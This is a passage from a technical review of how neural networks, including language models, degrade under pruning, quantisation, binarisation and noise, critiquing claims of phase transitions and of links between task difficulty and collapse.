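| Jankowski and colleagues | Weights removed, noise, reversed signs, with and without binarisation | No | Accuracy | 32, 64 and 128 hidden neurons | No scaling rule |
| Pesce and colleagues | Connections left | After every step | Accuracy, two entropies, changes in the weights | One size of each of two designs | Power laws near a critical density |
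| Pan and colleagues | Neurons switched off | No | Loss and accuracy | 10,000 to 60,000 training images | Two scaling rules, about equally good |
| Zhou and colleagues | Bits per weight | No | Accuracy, rank of the right answer, hidden states | Four models of similar size | No scaling rule |
| Saikumar and Varghese | Weights removed | No, but they updated the stored statistics | Accuracy, variance of activations | Several designs, not a size series | No scaling rule |
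| Seidler and Abel | Noise in the images | No | Accuracy | About 10,000 to 66 million parameters | Power law for the width of the drop |

None of these experiments meets all the requirements. Pesce and colleagues made their percolation fits at only one size of each network, and the crossing loss curves in Pan and colleagues' experiment differ in training data, not network size. Jankowski and colleagues varied network size and report quantitatively similar trends at all three sizes. If the width of the abrupt recovery were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons, it would be half as wide with 128 neurons as with 32. They did not measure the width, though, so the similar trends are only weak evidence against a phase transition.

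### Noisy images and classifiers of different sizes

Seidler and Abel used EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers in eight standard sizes, from B0 with 5.3 million parameters to B7 with 66 million. They took copies already trained on ImageNet and tested them on noisy ImageNet photographs. They also trained smaller networks of the same type on CIFAR-100, the smallest with about 10,000 parameters.

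The noise procedure comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It weakens the original image $x_0$ while adding Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with a standard deviation of 1:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon,\qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{s=0}^{t}(1-\beta_s),\qquad \beta_s=10^{-4}+4\cdot10^{-6}\,s .$$

The number of steps $t$ runs up to 5,000. By this formula, the image keeps 76% of its strength after 500 steps, 35% after 1,000 and 1.6% after 2,000.

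The accuracy of all eight standard networks dropped sharply towards zero between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Larger networks were generally more accurate and fell more steeply, but all failed at about the same noise level. Seidler and Abel put this critical noise at about 2,000 steps in one place and at 1,845.934 in another. The image is nearly twice as strong at the lower value, so reporting three decimals greatly overstates the experiment's precision.

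To measure the width of the drop, they chose two accuracy levels equally far from 50%, such as 10% and 90%, and measured the range of noise between them. They repeated this with other pairs of levels. In the networks trained on CIFAR-100, the width $\Delta$ shrank as a power of the number of parameters $N$:

$$\Delta\propto N^{-0.27}.$$

They round the exponent to 0.3 and report that the law held across three orders of magnitude. Ten times as many parameters would narrow the drop to 54% of its original width, and halving the width would take about 13 times as many.

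This is the right kind of measurement, but the shared critical noise was found in the large networks on ImageNet and the power law in the smaller ones on CIFAR-100. If the same law held for the large networks, the drop would be half as wide in B7 as in B0. Seidler and Abel trained the smaller networks because the scaling was not very pronounced in the large ones. They also did not check whether the accuracy curves coincide when rescaled. Plotting accuracy against $(t-t_c)\,N^{0.27}$, where $t_c$ is the critical noise, would test this directly.

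Another difficulty is that the smallest networks had very poor accuracy. Seidler and Abel acknowledge this but argue that the scaling matters more than practical usefulness. However, a network that never reaches 90% accuracy has no point at which it falls below 90%. The levels may be relative to each network's best accuracy, which would affect the measured widths, but the paper does not specify this.

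The shared critical noise may also depend more on the images than on the networks. Seidler and Abel suggest that no information is left at that point, which would make every classifier fail there, whatever its size, but this is probably too strong. At 1,846 steps the image still has 3% of its original strength, and averaging blocks of 32 by 32 pixels would reduce the noise to about the same level. Networks trained on noisy images might therefore work beyond the supposed limit, and testing some would show how much the limit depends on training.

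Seidler and Abel call their findings first results. They consider the tenfold range of the standard networks too small for a scaling study and recommend a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold range. They lacked the computing power to test enough other designs, so they cannot tell which networks share the exponent. They also did not study the effect of the amount of training data. They claim to have demonstrated that the principles of statistical mechanics hold for deep learning, a much broader claim than their evidence from one family of networks and one kind of noise supports.

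### Scores that count only perfect answers

A gradual decline can look like a collapse if the score gives credit only for fully correct answers. For example, if a language model must get all ten tokens of an answer right, and it gets each one right independently with probability $p$, its score is $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Score for ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
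| 80% | 11% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that were absent in small models and present in large ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scores such as exact match, and that scores with partial credit show steady improvement.

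*Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) illustrates the problem with real data. It tested whether quantised models still recite text they had memorised, using the Pythia language models, whose training text and lists of memorised passages are public. Each model received the first 32 tokens of a passage and had to reproduce the next 32 exactly. In the 410-million-parameter model, four-bit quantisation cut the success rate from 83% to 23% and raised perplexity on ordinary text from 8.9 to 15.4.

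Sasi concludes that quantisation erases memorised text faster than general ability. The comparison rests on a ratio,

$$s=\frac{\log m}{\log c},$$

where $m$ is the fraction of the original success rate that remains and $c$ is the original perplexity divided by the new one. A value above 1 is supposed to mean that memory fades faster, and for this model $s$ is 2.4. But the success rate multiplies together the chances of 32 tokens, while perplexity is an average per token. With independent, equally likely errors, accuracy per token would only have to fall from 99.4% to 95.5% to produce the observed drop. On the same assumption, $s$ would be about 1 for passages of 13 tokens and below 1 for shorter ones.

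So the conclusion depends partly on the length of the passages. It is safer for the one-billion-parameter model, where $s$ is about 8 and would stay above 1 for any passage longer than four tokens. Sasi found the same pattern with a second, unrelated way of quantising, but both tests used the same score, so this doesn't settle the matter. The loss of memory is real, though. In the 410-million-parameter model, the average number of correct tokens before the first mistake fell from about 28 to 12.

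Other collapses would still appear under a different score. In the two-bit models of Zhou and colleagues, the right answer fell thousands of places in the ranking, so a score that gives partial credit would also have shown a severe loss.

### Axes that squeeze the end of the range

A linear axis makes the collapse that Pesce and colleagues found near 1% of connections look sharper than it is. If accuracy declined smoothly as the remaining connections went from 3% to 0.3%, the decline would take up 2.7% of a linear axis from 0 to 100%, but 27% of a logarithmic axis from 100% down to 0.02%, the size of one of their 5,000 pruning steps.

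Equal steps also remove a growing share of the remaining connections as pruning proceeds. In an experiment with 5,000 steps, the first removes 0.02% of the connections present. With 1% left, one step removes 2% of what remains, and with 0.1% left it removes 20%. Only about 50 of the steps fall in the range where the collapse happens.

*Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) reports accuracy cliffs in two image networks, VGG16 and a vision transformer, and argues that they are a common result of extreme compression. The cliffs appear under several pruning strategies, so a single strategy is unlikely to be the cause. But one of the paper's comparisons is between a VGG16 with 94.24% of its weights removed, before the collapse, and one with 99.53% removed, after it. The second network has less than a twelfth as many weights as the first, so accuracy could have declined gradually between them.

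Seidler and Abel's noise axis has the same effect. Accuracy falls between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, and over that range the image becomes about 21 times weaker. But a phase transition would still appear on a logarithmic axis. If larger networks failed more abruptly at the same density, their curves would be steeper on either axis.

### Margins that shrink before accuracy falls

Accuracy also hides damage that has not yet changed any answers. For a classifier with two classes, call the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one the margin. The answer is right if the margin is positive. If the margins follow a normal distribution across images with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

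$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Now let damage reduce $\mu$ in a straight line to zero while $\sigma$ stays the same.

| Share of the mean margin lost | Accuracy if $\mu/\sigma$ starts at 4 | Accuracy if $\mu/\sigma$ starts at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
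| 75% | 84.1% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 65.5% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 57.9% | 97.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle column, the first half of the damage causes a drop of about two percentage points and the second half causes a drop of 48, although the margin shrinks at a constant rate. In the last column, almost all of the drop happens in the final 5%.

The last column could describe a larger network. If the margin is a sum of independent contributions from $n$ neurons, its mean grows as $n$ and its standard deviation as $\sqrt n$, so a hundred times as many neurons make the drop ten times narrower. In an infinitely large network the drop would be abrupt, even though no neuron influences another. Sharpening with size is therefore not enough to show that neurons behave collectively, like the atoms in a magnet, which align because of their neighbours.

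We can also compare Seidler and Abel's exponent with the one that independent contributions would give. If we widen every layer equally, the number of weights $N$ grows roughly as the square of the number of neurons per layer, so the drop would narrow as $N^{-0.25}$, close to their $N^{-0.27}$. The match may well be a coincidence, because larger EfficientNets are also deeper, and noise in an image affects many neurons together. Still, we should make this kind of comparison before reading a measured power law as a sign of critical behaviour.

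Something like a shrinking margin appears in language models with whole layers removed. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) divides a model's layers into a "silent" phase, before the right option stands out in the hidden states, and a "decisive" phase, after it does. Removing layers from the decisive phase can weaken the signal for the right option without changing the model's choice, but performance collapses once pruning reaches the silent phase.

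That collapse may also happen because pruning has reached layers the model cannot work without. In Qwen3-4B, the decisive phase makes up only the last 16.7% of the layers, and the model fails after losing relatively few layers. Across the models tested, those whose decisive phase started later tended to collapse earlier (correlation −0.96). *Breaking the Compression Barrier* similarly found that the changes after a cliff were concentrated in a few components. Such a drop can be abrupt in a network of any size, and where it occurs depends on the order in which the experimenter removes the parts.

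### Smooth laws for pruned networks

Before the recent interest in phase transitions, Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2020) had instead found a smooth law for repeated pruning and retraining in *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*. *Universality of Winning Tickets* later reinterpreted this law. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested it over orders of magnitude in width, depth, density and amount of training data, and it also held for large image networks trained on ImageNet.

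Their law uses a single quantity that combines width, depth and density. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) explains it as a rule for exchanging one of these for another without changing the error. As a simplified example, if the error depended only on the density times the square of the width, a network twice as wide would have the same error at a quarter of the density.

On a logarithmic density axis, the wider network's curve would have the same shape and steepness but sit at a lower density, and there would be no fixed density at which networks of all sizes fail. A phase transition would instead make the curves steeper as the networks grew. The position of the drop is less reliable evidence, because percolation also predicts that wider networks can survive at lower density. Pruning several widths of one network in the same way and measuring the steepness on a logarithmic axis would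 help distinguish the two accounts.

Sengupta and colleagues later fitted smooth formulas to compressed language models, whereas Ma and colleagues attribute phase transitions in such models to three kinds of redundancy, which pruning, quantisation and low-rank approximation each exploit. *Capability-Guided Compression* (2026) builds on Ma and colleagues' work. A smooth law is compatible with a steep drop, so the reports of sharp drops do not refute Rosenfeld and colleagues. Their law describes networks after retraining and does not predict how abruptly a network fails without retraining.

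### Three regimes of pruning

Zhou, Yang and colleagues also borrowed from statistical physics in *A Three-regime Model of Network Pruning* (2023), mainly to decide how long to train a network before pruning it. (This is a different group from the one that studied two-bit language models.) They call the density of the pruned network its "load" and the amount of randomness in the original training its "temperature". Fewer passes through the training data or smaller batches raise the temperature.

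They produced thousands of pruned networks, most of them versions of a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The main experiment combined nine densities from 5% to 80% with training lengths from 10 to 160 passes. They retrained two copies of each pruned network with different random choices, then compared the copies in two ways.

The first comparison mixes the weights of the two copies in every proportion and looks for the mixture with the highest training error:

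$$\text{connectivity}=\tfrac12(E_1+E_2)-E_{\max}.$$

If both copies have 2% error and the worst mixture has 30%, the connectivity is −28 percentage points, and a barrier separates the copies. A value near zero means that retraining led both to the same low-error region. The second comparison uses CKA to measure how similar the two copies' outputs are.

| Regime | Barrier between the copies | Outputs | What improves the pruned network |
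|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Less similar | Higher temperature in the original training |
| II-A | No | Less similar | Lower temperature |
| II-B | No | More similar | (usually the lowest error) |

Heavily pruned networks therefore did better after shorter original training, and lightly pruned ones after longer training. The group found qualitatively similar results with other image networks and datasets, another optimiser, and a translation task.

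The boundary of regime I is sharp, because the barrier appears within a narrow range of density and training length. The boundary between II-A and II-B is much smoother, and the group notes that it need not be seen as a phase transition blurred by the networks' finite size. The same caution applies to the sharp boundary until someone tests whether it narrows as the networks get larger. The group varied network width from half to eight times the standard, but treated width as another form of load.

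Pan and colleagues also identified three regimes in 2026, but they defined them by whether more training data lowers the loss of a damaged network. The 2023 regimes are defined by how two retrained copies relate to each other. Measuring connectivity and the effect of training data in the same pruned networks would show whether any of the boundaries coincide.

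## Does task difficulty decide how a network fails?

A harder task could make a network fail after less damage, or it could make its performance fall more steeply. It could also change the kind of failure, as in the digit experiments, where only the hard-task networks collapsed under binarisation and then recovered abruptly. These are separate claims, and evidence for one can count against another.

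The experiments also hold different things fixed. Jankowski and colleagues trained a separate network for each task, so the task could shape the weights. Most studies of language models damage a single model and test it on both easy and hard problems. Because the weights are the same for both, any difference in the results must come from the problems or the scoring.

### Defining difficulty by damage

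Jankowski and colleagues propose measuring a task's difficulty by how much accuracy a network trained on it loses under binarisation or the same-sign shuffle (scheme B). Networks trained on 0 and 3 lost very little under binarisation, so this pair counts as easy. Networks trained on 1 and 7 fell to about 50% accuracy, and those trained on 7 and 9 lost almost 50 percentage points, so both pairs count as hard. The definition does not use structural similarity, which the group had used to choose its first pairs, so the measure could also apply to data other than images.

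A network that depends on the trained sizes of its weights will do badly under both kinds of damage, so the 0.96 correlation between the two losses is not an independent check.

The definition is also circular if we use it to explain fragility, because if "hard" means that binarisation ruins the network, then hard tasks produce fragile networks by definition. The measure has a ceiling too. A network with two classes can lose only about 50 points of accuracy before it reaches chance, so all pairs that fall that far look equally hard. The measure also depends on how the weights are binarised. Rescaling the signs to the average size of the original weights might reduce the accuracy loss for some pairs without changing the task.

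By a more ordinary standard, none of these tasks is hard. Undamaged networks exceed 98% accuracy on every pair, including 1 and 7.

An independent measure of difficulty, one not taken from the damaged network, could be the number of training images needed to reach 98% accuracy, the error of a much simpler classifier, or the time people take to tell two digits apart. The group has already published two candidates for all 45 pairs, structural similarity and undamaged accuracy, but compares structural similarity with the new measure only for the pairs 0/7 and 7/9. Correlating either candidate with the loss from binarisation would take minutes. Undamaged accuracy would be a rough guide, because the accuracies of most pairs differ by only a few mistakes in about 2,000 test images.

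### Starting accuracy, margins and spare capacity

Pesce and colleagues compared two datasets of different difficulty. Before any damage, their fully connected network reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST but only 86.1% on the Japanese characters of KMNIST, and their convolutional network reached 99.1% and 92.5%. Under pruning, both networks' accuracy fell earlier but more gradually on KMNIST than on MNIST. These results support the first claim and contradict the second.

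Accuracy may fall earlier on KMNIST partly because it starts lower. If we call a network broken when its accuracy drops below 80%, the fully connected network can lose 17 points on MNIST before it breaks, but only 6 on KMNIST.

Margins could explain why accuracy falls earlier and more gradually on KMNIST. In the simple model of the previous section, both happen when the average margin is small relative to its spread. This ratio is probably lower for KMNIST, since the networks make more mistakes on it.

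The same model does not explain the digit pairs. Accuracies of 99.7% on 0 and 7 and 98.7% on 7 and 9 correspond to ratios of 2.75 and 2.23. If damage halved the average margin in both networks, accuracy would fall to 91.5% and 86.7%, a difference of only five points. Binarisation produced a far larger difference, so it must disturb the hard-task networks' scores much more relative to their margins. That could happen if similar digits share most of their ink, as in the nine-pixel example. An experimenter could test this by measuring how far binarisation shifts each score difference and dividing the shift by the original margin.

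Spare capacity is another possible cause. The easy-task networks needed only two singular patterns per layer, while the hard-task networks needed more, yet both had 64 hidden neurons. The easy-task networks may survive more damage because they have more unused capacity. If so, a hard-task network with 128 neurons should be noticeably more robust than one with 32. Jankowski and colleagues report similar trends at both sizes, which counts against this explanation, though a fourfold range is small.

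It is also unclear whether the abrupt recovery is specific to a distinct class of hard tasks. A network that loses little accuracy to binarisation has little to recover, so an easy task cannot produce a large jump in accuracy. Recovery curves for all 45 pairs would show whether the jump shrinks steadily as the pairs get easier or disappears at some level of difficulty.

### Small weights and difficult tasks

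*Junk DNA Hypothesis* (Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of language models, found a smooth relation between task difficulty and damage. It argued that a trained model's small weights look useless but hold knowledge needed for difficult tasks. The group used four settings to vary the difficulty without changing the task.

| What the group varied | Test | Easiest version | Hardest version |
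|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples for the task | GLUE (language understanding) | Full training set | Small sample |
| Answer options | MMLU (exam questions) | Two | Four |
| Text supplied with the question | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Short extract containing the answer | No text at all |
| Worked examples in the prompt | MMLU | Five | None |

In the first setting, the group pruned a small model, RoBERTa, and then trained it on the task. In the other three, the group pruned the larger Vicuna-7B without further training. In all four, removing small weights did more harm as the task became harder. For instance, Vicuna could lose up to 14% of its weights without a drop in score when given five worked examples, but not when given none.

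The group also compared different tasks and found the same pattern. It defined a task's difficulty as the gap between human and model scores, divided by the human score. This gave 18% for PIQA, 38% for HellaSwag and 60% for OpenBookQA, which all test everyday knowledge and reasoning.

Yin and colleagues describe these relations as smooth and monotonic, with no threshold at which a task becomes too hard for a pruned model. Their main statistic, the rank correlation between the amount of pruning and the score, was at least 0.975 at every difficulty tested. This can't establish smoothness, because a curve that dips slightly at each step and then collapses also has a perfect rank correlation, so the evidence for a smooth relation comes from the plotted curves.

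The scoring method could produce some of the pattern. The group divides each loss by the original score without subtracting the score expected from guessing. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions and picks at random on the rest, and pruning halves that 40%. The measured loss would be less than half, because some random answers are correct.

| Options | Score before pruning | Score after pruning | Relative loss |
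|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 70% | 60% | 14% |
| Three | 60% | 47% | 22% |
| Four | 55% | 40% | 27% |

The loss of knowledge is identical in each row, but the version with four options appears almost twice as fragile as the version with two. The comparison between tasks has a similar problem. Vicuna-13B scored 78.4% on PIQA and 36.4% on OpenBookQA before pruning, so a loss of five points would be a relative drop of 6% on the first and 14% on the second.

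These objections do not apply equally to all the settings. Changing the number of worked examples changes the score before pruning, but not the score expected from guessing. It is plausible that harder versions of a task tolerate less pruning, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Easy and hard problems in one compressed model

Later studies used problems that differ more widely in difficulty. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* pruned two models trained to reason at length before answering. It used SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, and did no retraining. The table gives the scores in per cent for the larger model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

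| Sparsity | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | FOLIO (logic) | Temporal Sequences (working out schedules) | MuSiQue (linked facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 | 13.0 |
| 30% | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 | 14.0 |
| 40% | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 | 0.0 |
| 80% | 0.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 | 0.0 |

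The paper concludes that the collapse point depends on task difficulty. It calls AIME the hardest of the first three tests because compression lowered its score most, which is circular in the same way as the digit measure. But the scores before compression put the three tests in the same order, so the conclusion does not depend on the circular reasoning.

The table supports the claim that harder tasks fail earlier, but not that they fail more steeply. AIME loses 30 points in its worst step, from 40% to 50% sparsity. Scores on Temporal Sequences, the easiest test, hold up until 60% and then drop 80 points in a single step. The smaller model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, behaved similarly. These are single runs, and AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Noise of that size could not reverse the order.

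The late collapse may also be a different kind of failure. Guessing would earn 25% on Temporal Sequences, which has four options, and 33% on FOLIO, which has three. The models scored only 15.6% and 11.8%, which suggests that they often gave no usable answer. By then pruning had probably damaged their ability to produce coherent text, which every task requires. Performance on AIME had collapsed much earlier, at a sparsity where the model still scored almost perfectly on Temporal Sequences.

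Quantisation also reduces performance more on hard problems. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found losses up to four times as large on AIME as on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) compared problems within one dataset, MATH, which grades them by difficulty from level 1 to 5. Quantisation barely affected performance at levels 1 and 2 but reduced it much more at levels 3 to 5.

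For the quantised models, that comparison counts only problems that the original model had solved. This reduces the effect of the lower starting accuracy but does not remove it, because a model may solve a hard problem by a narrow margin. The results also show only how errors are distributed across the levels, and MATH has more problems at the higher levels. The share of previously solved problems lost at each level would be easier to interpret.

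Yin and colleagues had reported that the effect of quantisation, unlike that of pruning, had no clear relation to task difficulty. Their tasks varied in options and supplied text, while those in later studies varied mainly in how much reasoning they required, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

When a network is heavily damaged, whether it loses more on a harder task can depend on whether we measure the loss relative to the original score or in percentage points. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. Four-bit GPTQ removed 7% of the original score on GSM8K and 34% on MATH-500. Removing half the weights with Wanda removed 75% of the score on both. In percentage points, the pruned model lost 57 on GSM8K and 23 on MATH-500, because its original score on GSM8K was higher.

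### Reasoning and recall

Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression largely preserves factual knowledge and mainly harms reasoning. After pruning with Wanda, Llama kept 84% of its original score on knowledge tests and 40% on reasoning tests. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* concludes that pruning harms knowledge more than reasoning, because scores on MuSiQue fell before those on AIME.

Test format explains part of this disagreement. The knowledge tests in *UNICOMP* are multiple-choice, whereas MuSiQue requires the model to supply the answer without any reference text. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the pruned Llama fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. Its raw score dropped by a third, but its lead over guessing shrank from 36 points to 16, a loss of 57%. On GSM8K, where guessing scores almost nothing, it fell from 76.8% to 19.5%, a loss of 75%. Pruning still harms reasoning more than knowledge,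 but the difference is smaller once guessing is taken into account.

The pruned Llama's score on GPQA-Diamond, a reasoning test with four options per question, fell from 33.3% to 23.3%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Von Rad and colleagues attribute the model's comparative robustness on this test, where it kept 70% of its original score, to the format. But a score below the guessing level is no sign that the model kept any of its ability on the test.

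Factual recall seems more fragile when the model isn't given answer options. Zhou and colleagues' four-bit Llama, for example, lost 27% of its facts but only two points on MMLU. An older study, *The Cost of Compression* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023), pruned the smallest weights of several language models and tested some of them with fill-in-the-blank facts. Pruning 10 to 30% of the weights had little effect, but above 50% the models' factual knowledge declined rapidly.

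Each MuSiQue question requires several facts and a way to combine them, so it is not a pure test of recall either. The starting score on MuSiQue was also only 13%. A fairer comparison would use single-fact questions and short deductions in the same open format, chosen so that the original model answers both types equally reliably.

### The length of the answer

Hard problems usually need long answers, which give a damaged model more opportunities to go wrong. If each token carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of a fatal mistake, 97% of 270-token answers would avoid one, but only 71% of 3,489-token answers would.

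Song and Zheng (2026) measured those average lengths in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on two programming tests, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. They removed neurons from the model's feed-forward blocks without retraining and let it try each problem 512 times. With 30% of these neurons removed, the number of problems it solved at least once fell by 2.5% on HumanEval+ and by 32% on LiveCodeBench. A second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, showed the same contrast. Both models have alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and choose a few of them for each token. When Song and Zheng removed whole experts instead of neurons, the drop was not always larger on LiveCodeBench.

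To separate the effect of answer length from that of starting accuracy, Song and Zheng selected the 28 LiveCodeBench problems that the original Qwen model had solved in every attempt. They split these problems into two equal groups by the length of the original answers. After the same 30% pruning, the model solved the problems with shorter answers in 65.0% of attempts and those with longer answers in 29.9%. Both groups started at 100% on the same test, so neither the starting score nor the number of answer options can explain the gap.

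A constant risk per token would give roughly these two figures if the longer answers had about 2.8 times as many tokens. Comparing the actual lengths would show whether the risk per token was the same in both groups or higher for the longer answers. Song and Zheng warn that length may be a proxy for several other demands of a problem. Problems with perfect records can also differ in how reliably the model solves them, since 512 attempts may not distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

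Each group had only fourteen problems, but a broader comparison gave the same result. Among programming problems with nearly equal original success rates, those with longer answers lost more accuracy in both models, at every level of feed-forward pruning from 5% to 50%. In mathematics, the result depended more on how Song and Zheng grouped the problems.

The length limit did not cause most of these failures. In the group with longer answers, only 2% of the pruned model's attempts reached the limit, while at least 68% finished within it but gave a wrong answer. Correct answers had become rarer, but the model still solved all 14 problems at least once.

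Pruning also reduced the success rate by different factors on different problems. With 40% of its feed-forward neurons removed, Qwen solved 63% of the problems in AIME 2026 at least once, whereas a uniform reduction would have left it solving about 92%. The gap has a wide margin of error, from 13 to 45 points, because the test has only 30 problems, but it suggests that some problems lost nearly all their correct answers while others lost few. An average score can therefore decline gradually even when the network fails abruptly on individual problems, at different levels of damage. Measuring the success rate on each problem after each of many small pruning steps would show how steep those failures are, and whether they are steeper for harder problems.

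## What damage can show about learned structure

Experimenters who damage a network mostly reason that if removing a feature of the weights makes performance collapse, the network had stored what it learned in that feature. They also reason that if performance holds up, the network did not need the feature. Jankowski and colleagues use both inferences to argue that the signs of the weights matter more than their sizes. Their networks fell to chance when a shuffle moved the signs, and the easy-task networks stayed accurate when a shuffle moved only the sizes.

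A collapse in performance shows that a network relied on a learned property of its weights only if the damage removed that property and little else. Binarisation removes the differences in size between weights, but it also makes the weights about twenty times as large. Pruning leaves an image network's stored normalisation statistics out of date, and Saikumar and Varghese recovered much of the lost accuracy by updating them. The property must also have come from training, but the signs of most weights in a large language model may be left over from its random starting weights.

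Defenders of the method can answer these objections with further experiments. For example, the same-sign shuffle leaves a layer's scale unchanged, and it produced almost exactly the same ranking of digit pairs as binarisation. Comparing the trained weights with saved starting weights would show which signs training had changed. Other objections are harder to answer because they apply even when D removes exactly F.

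### Equivalent networks that break differently

Take a ReLU neuron with one input weight $w$ and one output weight $v$. For any positive number $s$,

$$\frac{v}{s}\,\phi(s\,w\,x)=v\,\phi(w\,x),$$

so input and output weights of 1 and 1 give exactly the same function as 0.01 and 100. Now add noise of 0.1 to the input weight and feed in an input of 1. The first neuron's contribution rises from 1 to 1.1, an error of 0.1. The second neuron's contribution rises from 1 to 11, an error of 10. If we add the same noise to the output weight instead, the first neuron is off by 0.1 again and the second by only 0.001.

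We can compare other kinds of damage by adding a second neuron. Suppose neuron A reads one pixel, $x_1$, and neuron B reads another, $x_2$. B's input and output weights are both 0.2, and A's are either both 1 or the rescaled values.

| Damage | Output if A has weights 1 and 1 | Output if A has weights 0.01 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $x_1+0.04x_2$ | $x_1+0.04x_2$ |
| Noise of 0.1 on A's input weight | $1.1x_1+0.04x_2$ | $11x_1+0.04x_2$ |
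| Smaller input weight removed | $x_1$ | $0.04x_2$ |
| All weights binarised | $x_1+x_2$ | $x_1+x_2$ |
| Smaller input weight removed, the rest binarised | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| Signs multiplied by the average weight size of each receiving neuron | $0.6x_1+0.12x_2$ | $0.5x_1+10x_2$ |

Magnitude pruning removes the unimportant neuron from the first version and the important one from the second. Binarisation gives the same result for both, because multiplying a weight by a positive number doesn't change its sign. This is a point in favour of Jankowski and colleagues. Apart from the effect of the biases, which the rescaling also changes, the accuracy of a fully binarised network does not depend on how training divided the scale between layers. Recovery under pruning can depend on this division, so two networks that compute the same function could recover at different sparsities, or only one could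 recover. The last row shows that the division also affects a gentler form of binarisation, which keeps an average weight size for each neuron.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the same rescaling to challenge a popular theory that networks do better on new data if training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. They proved that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling can make the loss curve arbitrarily sharply around almost any minimum without changing the network's outputs. When the rescaling multiplies the input weights by 0.01, the curvature along those weights grows 10,000-fold. Le Cun and colleagues' saliency multiplies this curvature by the square of the weight, which shrinks 10,000-fold, so in theory the saliency stays the same.

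*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) reports the same problem in a large network, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. After the trained network was randomly rescaled, magnitude pruning selected different weights, and accuracy after retraining dropped sharply. The paper proposes scoring each weight by multiplying the absolute weights along each route through it, then adding up the products. In the example above, A's route scores 1 in both versions and B's scores 0.04, so this rule always removes B. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) makes a similar point about whole neurons. Rescaling can put them in any order if we rank them by the variance of their activations, but not if we multiply that variance by the squared size of their outgoing weights.

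The obvious reply is that nobody rescales networks this way in an ordinary experiment. Training also limits how far the scales can drift apart. Let $a$ be the list of a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias, and $b$ the list of its output weights. The loss $L$ is the same for $sa$ and $b/s$ whatever $s$ is, so its derivative with respect to $s$ is zero. At $s=1$ this gives

$$a\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=b\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

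When plain gradient descent takes very small steps, the squared lengths of $a$ and $b$ both change at a rate of $-2a\cdot\partial L/\partial a$, so the difference between them stays constant. If an easy-task network and a hard-task network start from the same distribution of weights, their scales should stay roughly comparable.

This reply is good but incomplete, because Jankowski and colleagues trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the difference need not stay constant. The reply is weaker still for comparisons between networks with different designs or training methods. In the feed-forward blocks of Llama, for example, the row of $W_{\text{up}}$ that feeds a neuron can grow by any factor without changing the network's function if the weights applied to the neuron's output shrink by the same factor. AWQ, one of the quantisation methods tested on that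 model, uses a similar rescaling. Before rounding, it enlarges selected weights and shrinks the values they multiply to match, which leaves the function unchanged but makes the rounded model perform better.

### What a collapse says about the task

Results from networks trained with binary weights from the start suggest that telling 7s from 9s doesn't require finely graded weights, even though binarisation reduced the networks trained on those digits to about 50% accuracy. The binary network of Courbariaux and colleagues made only 129 errors on 10,000 test images of digits. About 2,000 of those images are 7s and 9s, so even if every error had been on a 7 or a 9, the network would have classified more than 93% of them correctly.

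The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model with two billion parameters whose main layers use only the weights −1, 0 and +1, multiplied by a common scale. The same three values remain in a digit network after pruning and binarisation. The language model performed about as well as ordinary models of similar size, because training could adapt to the restriction.

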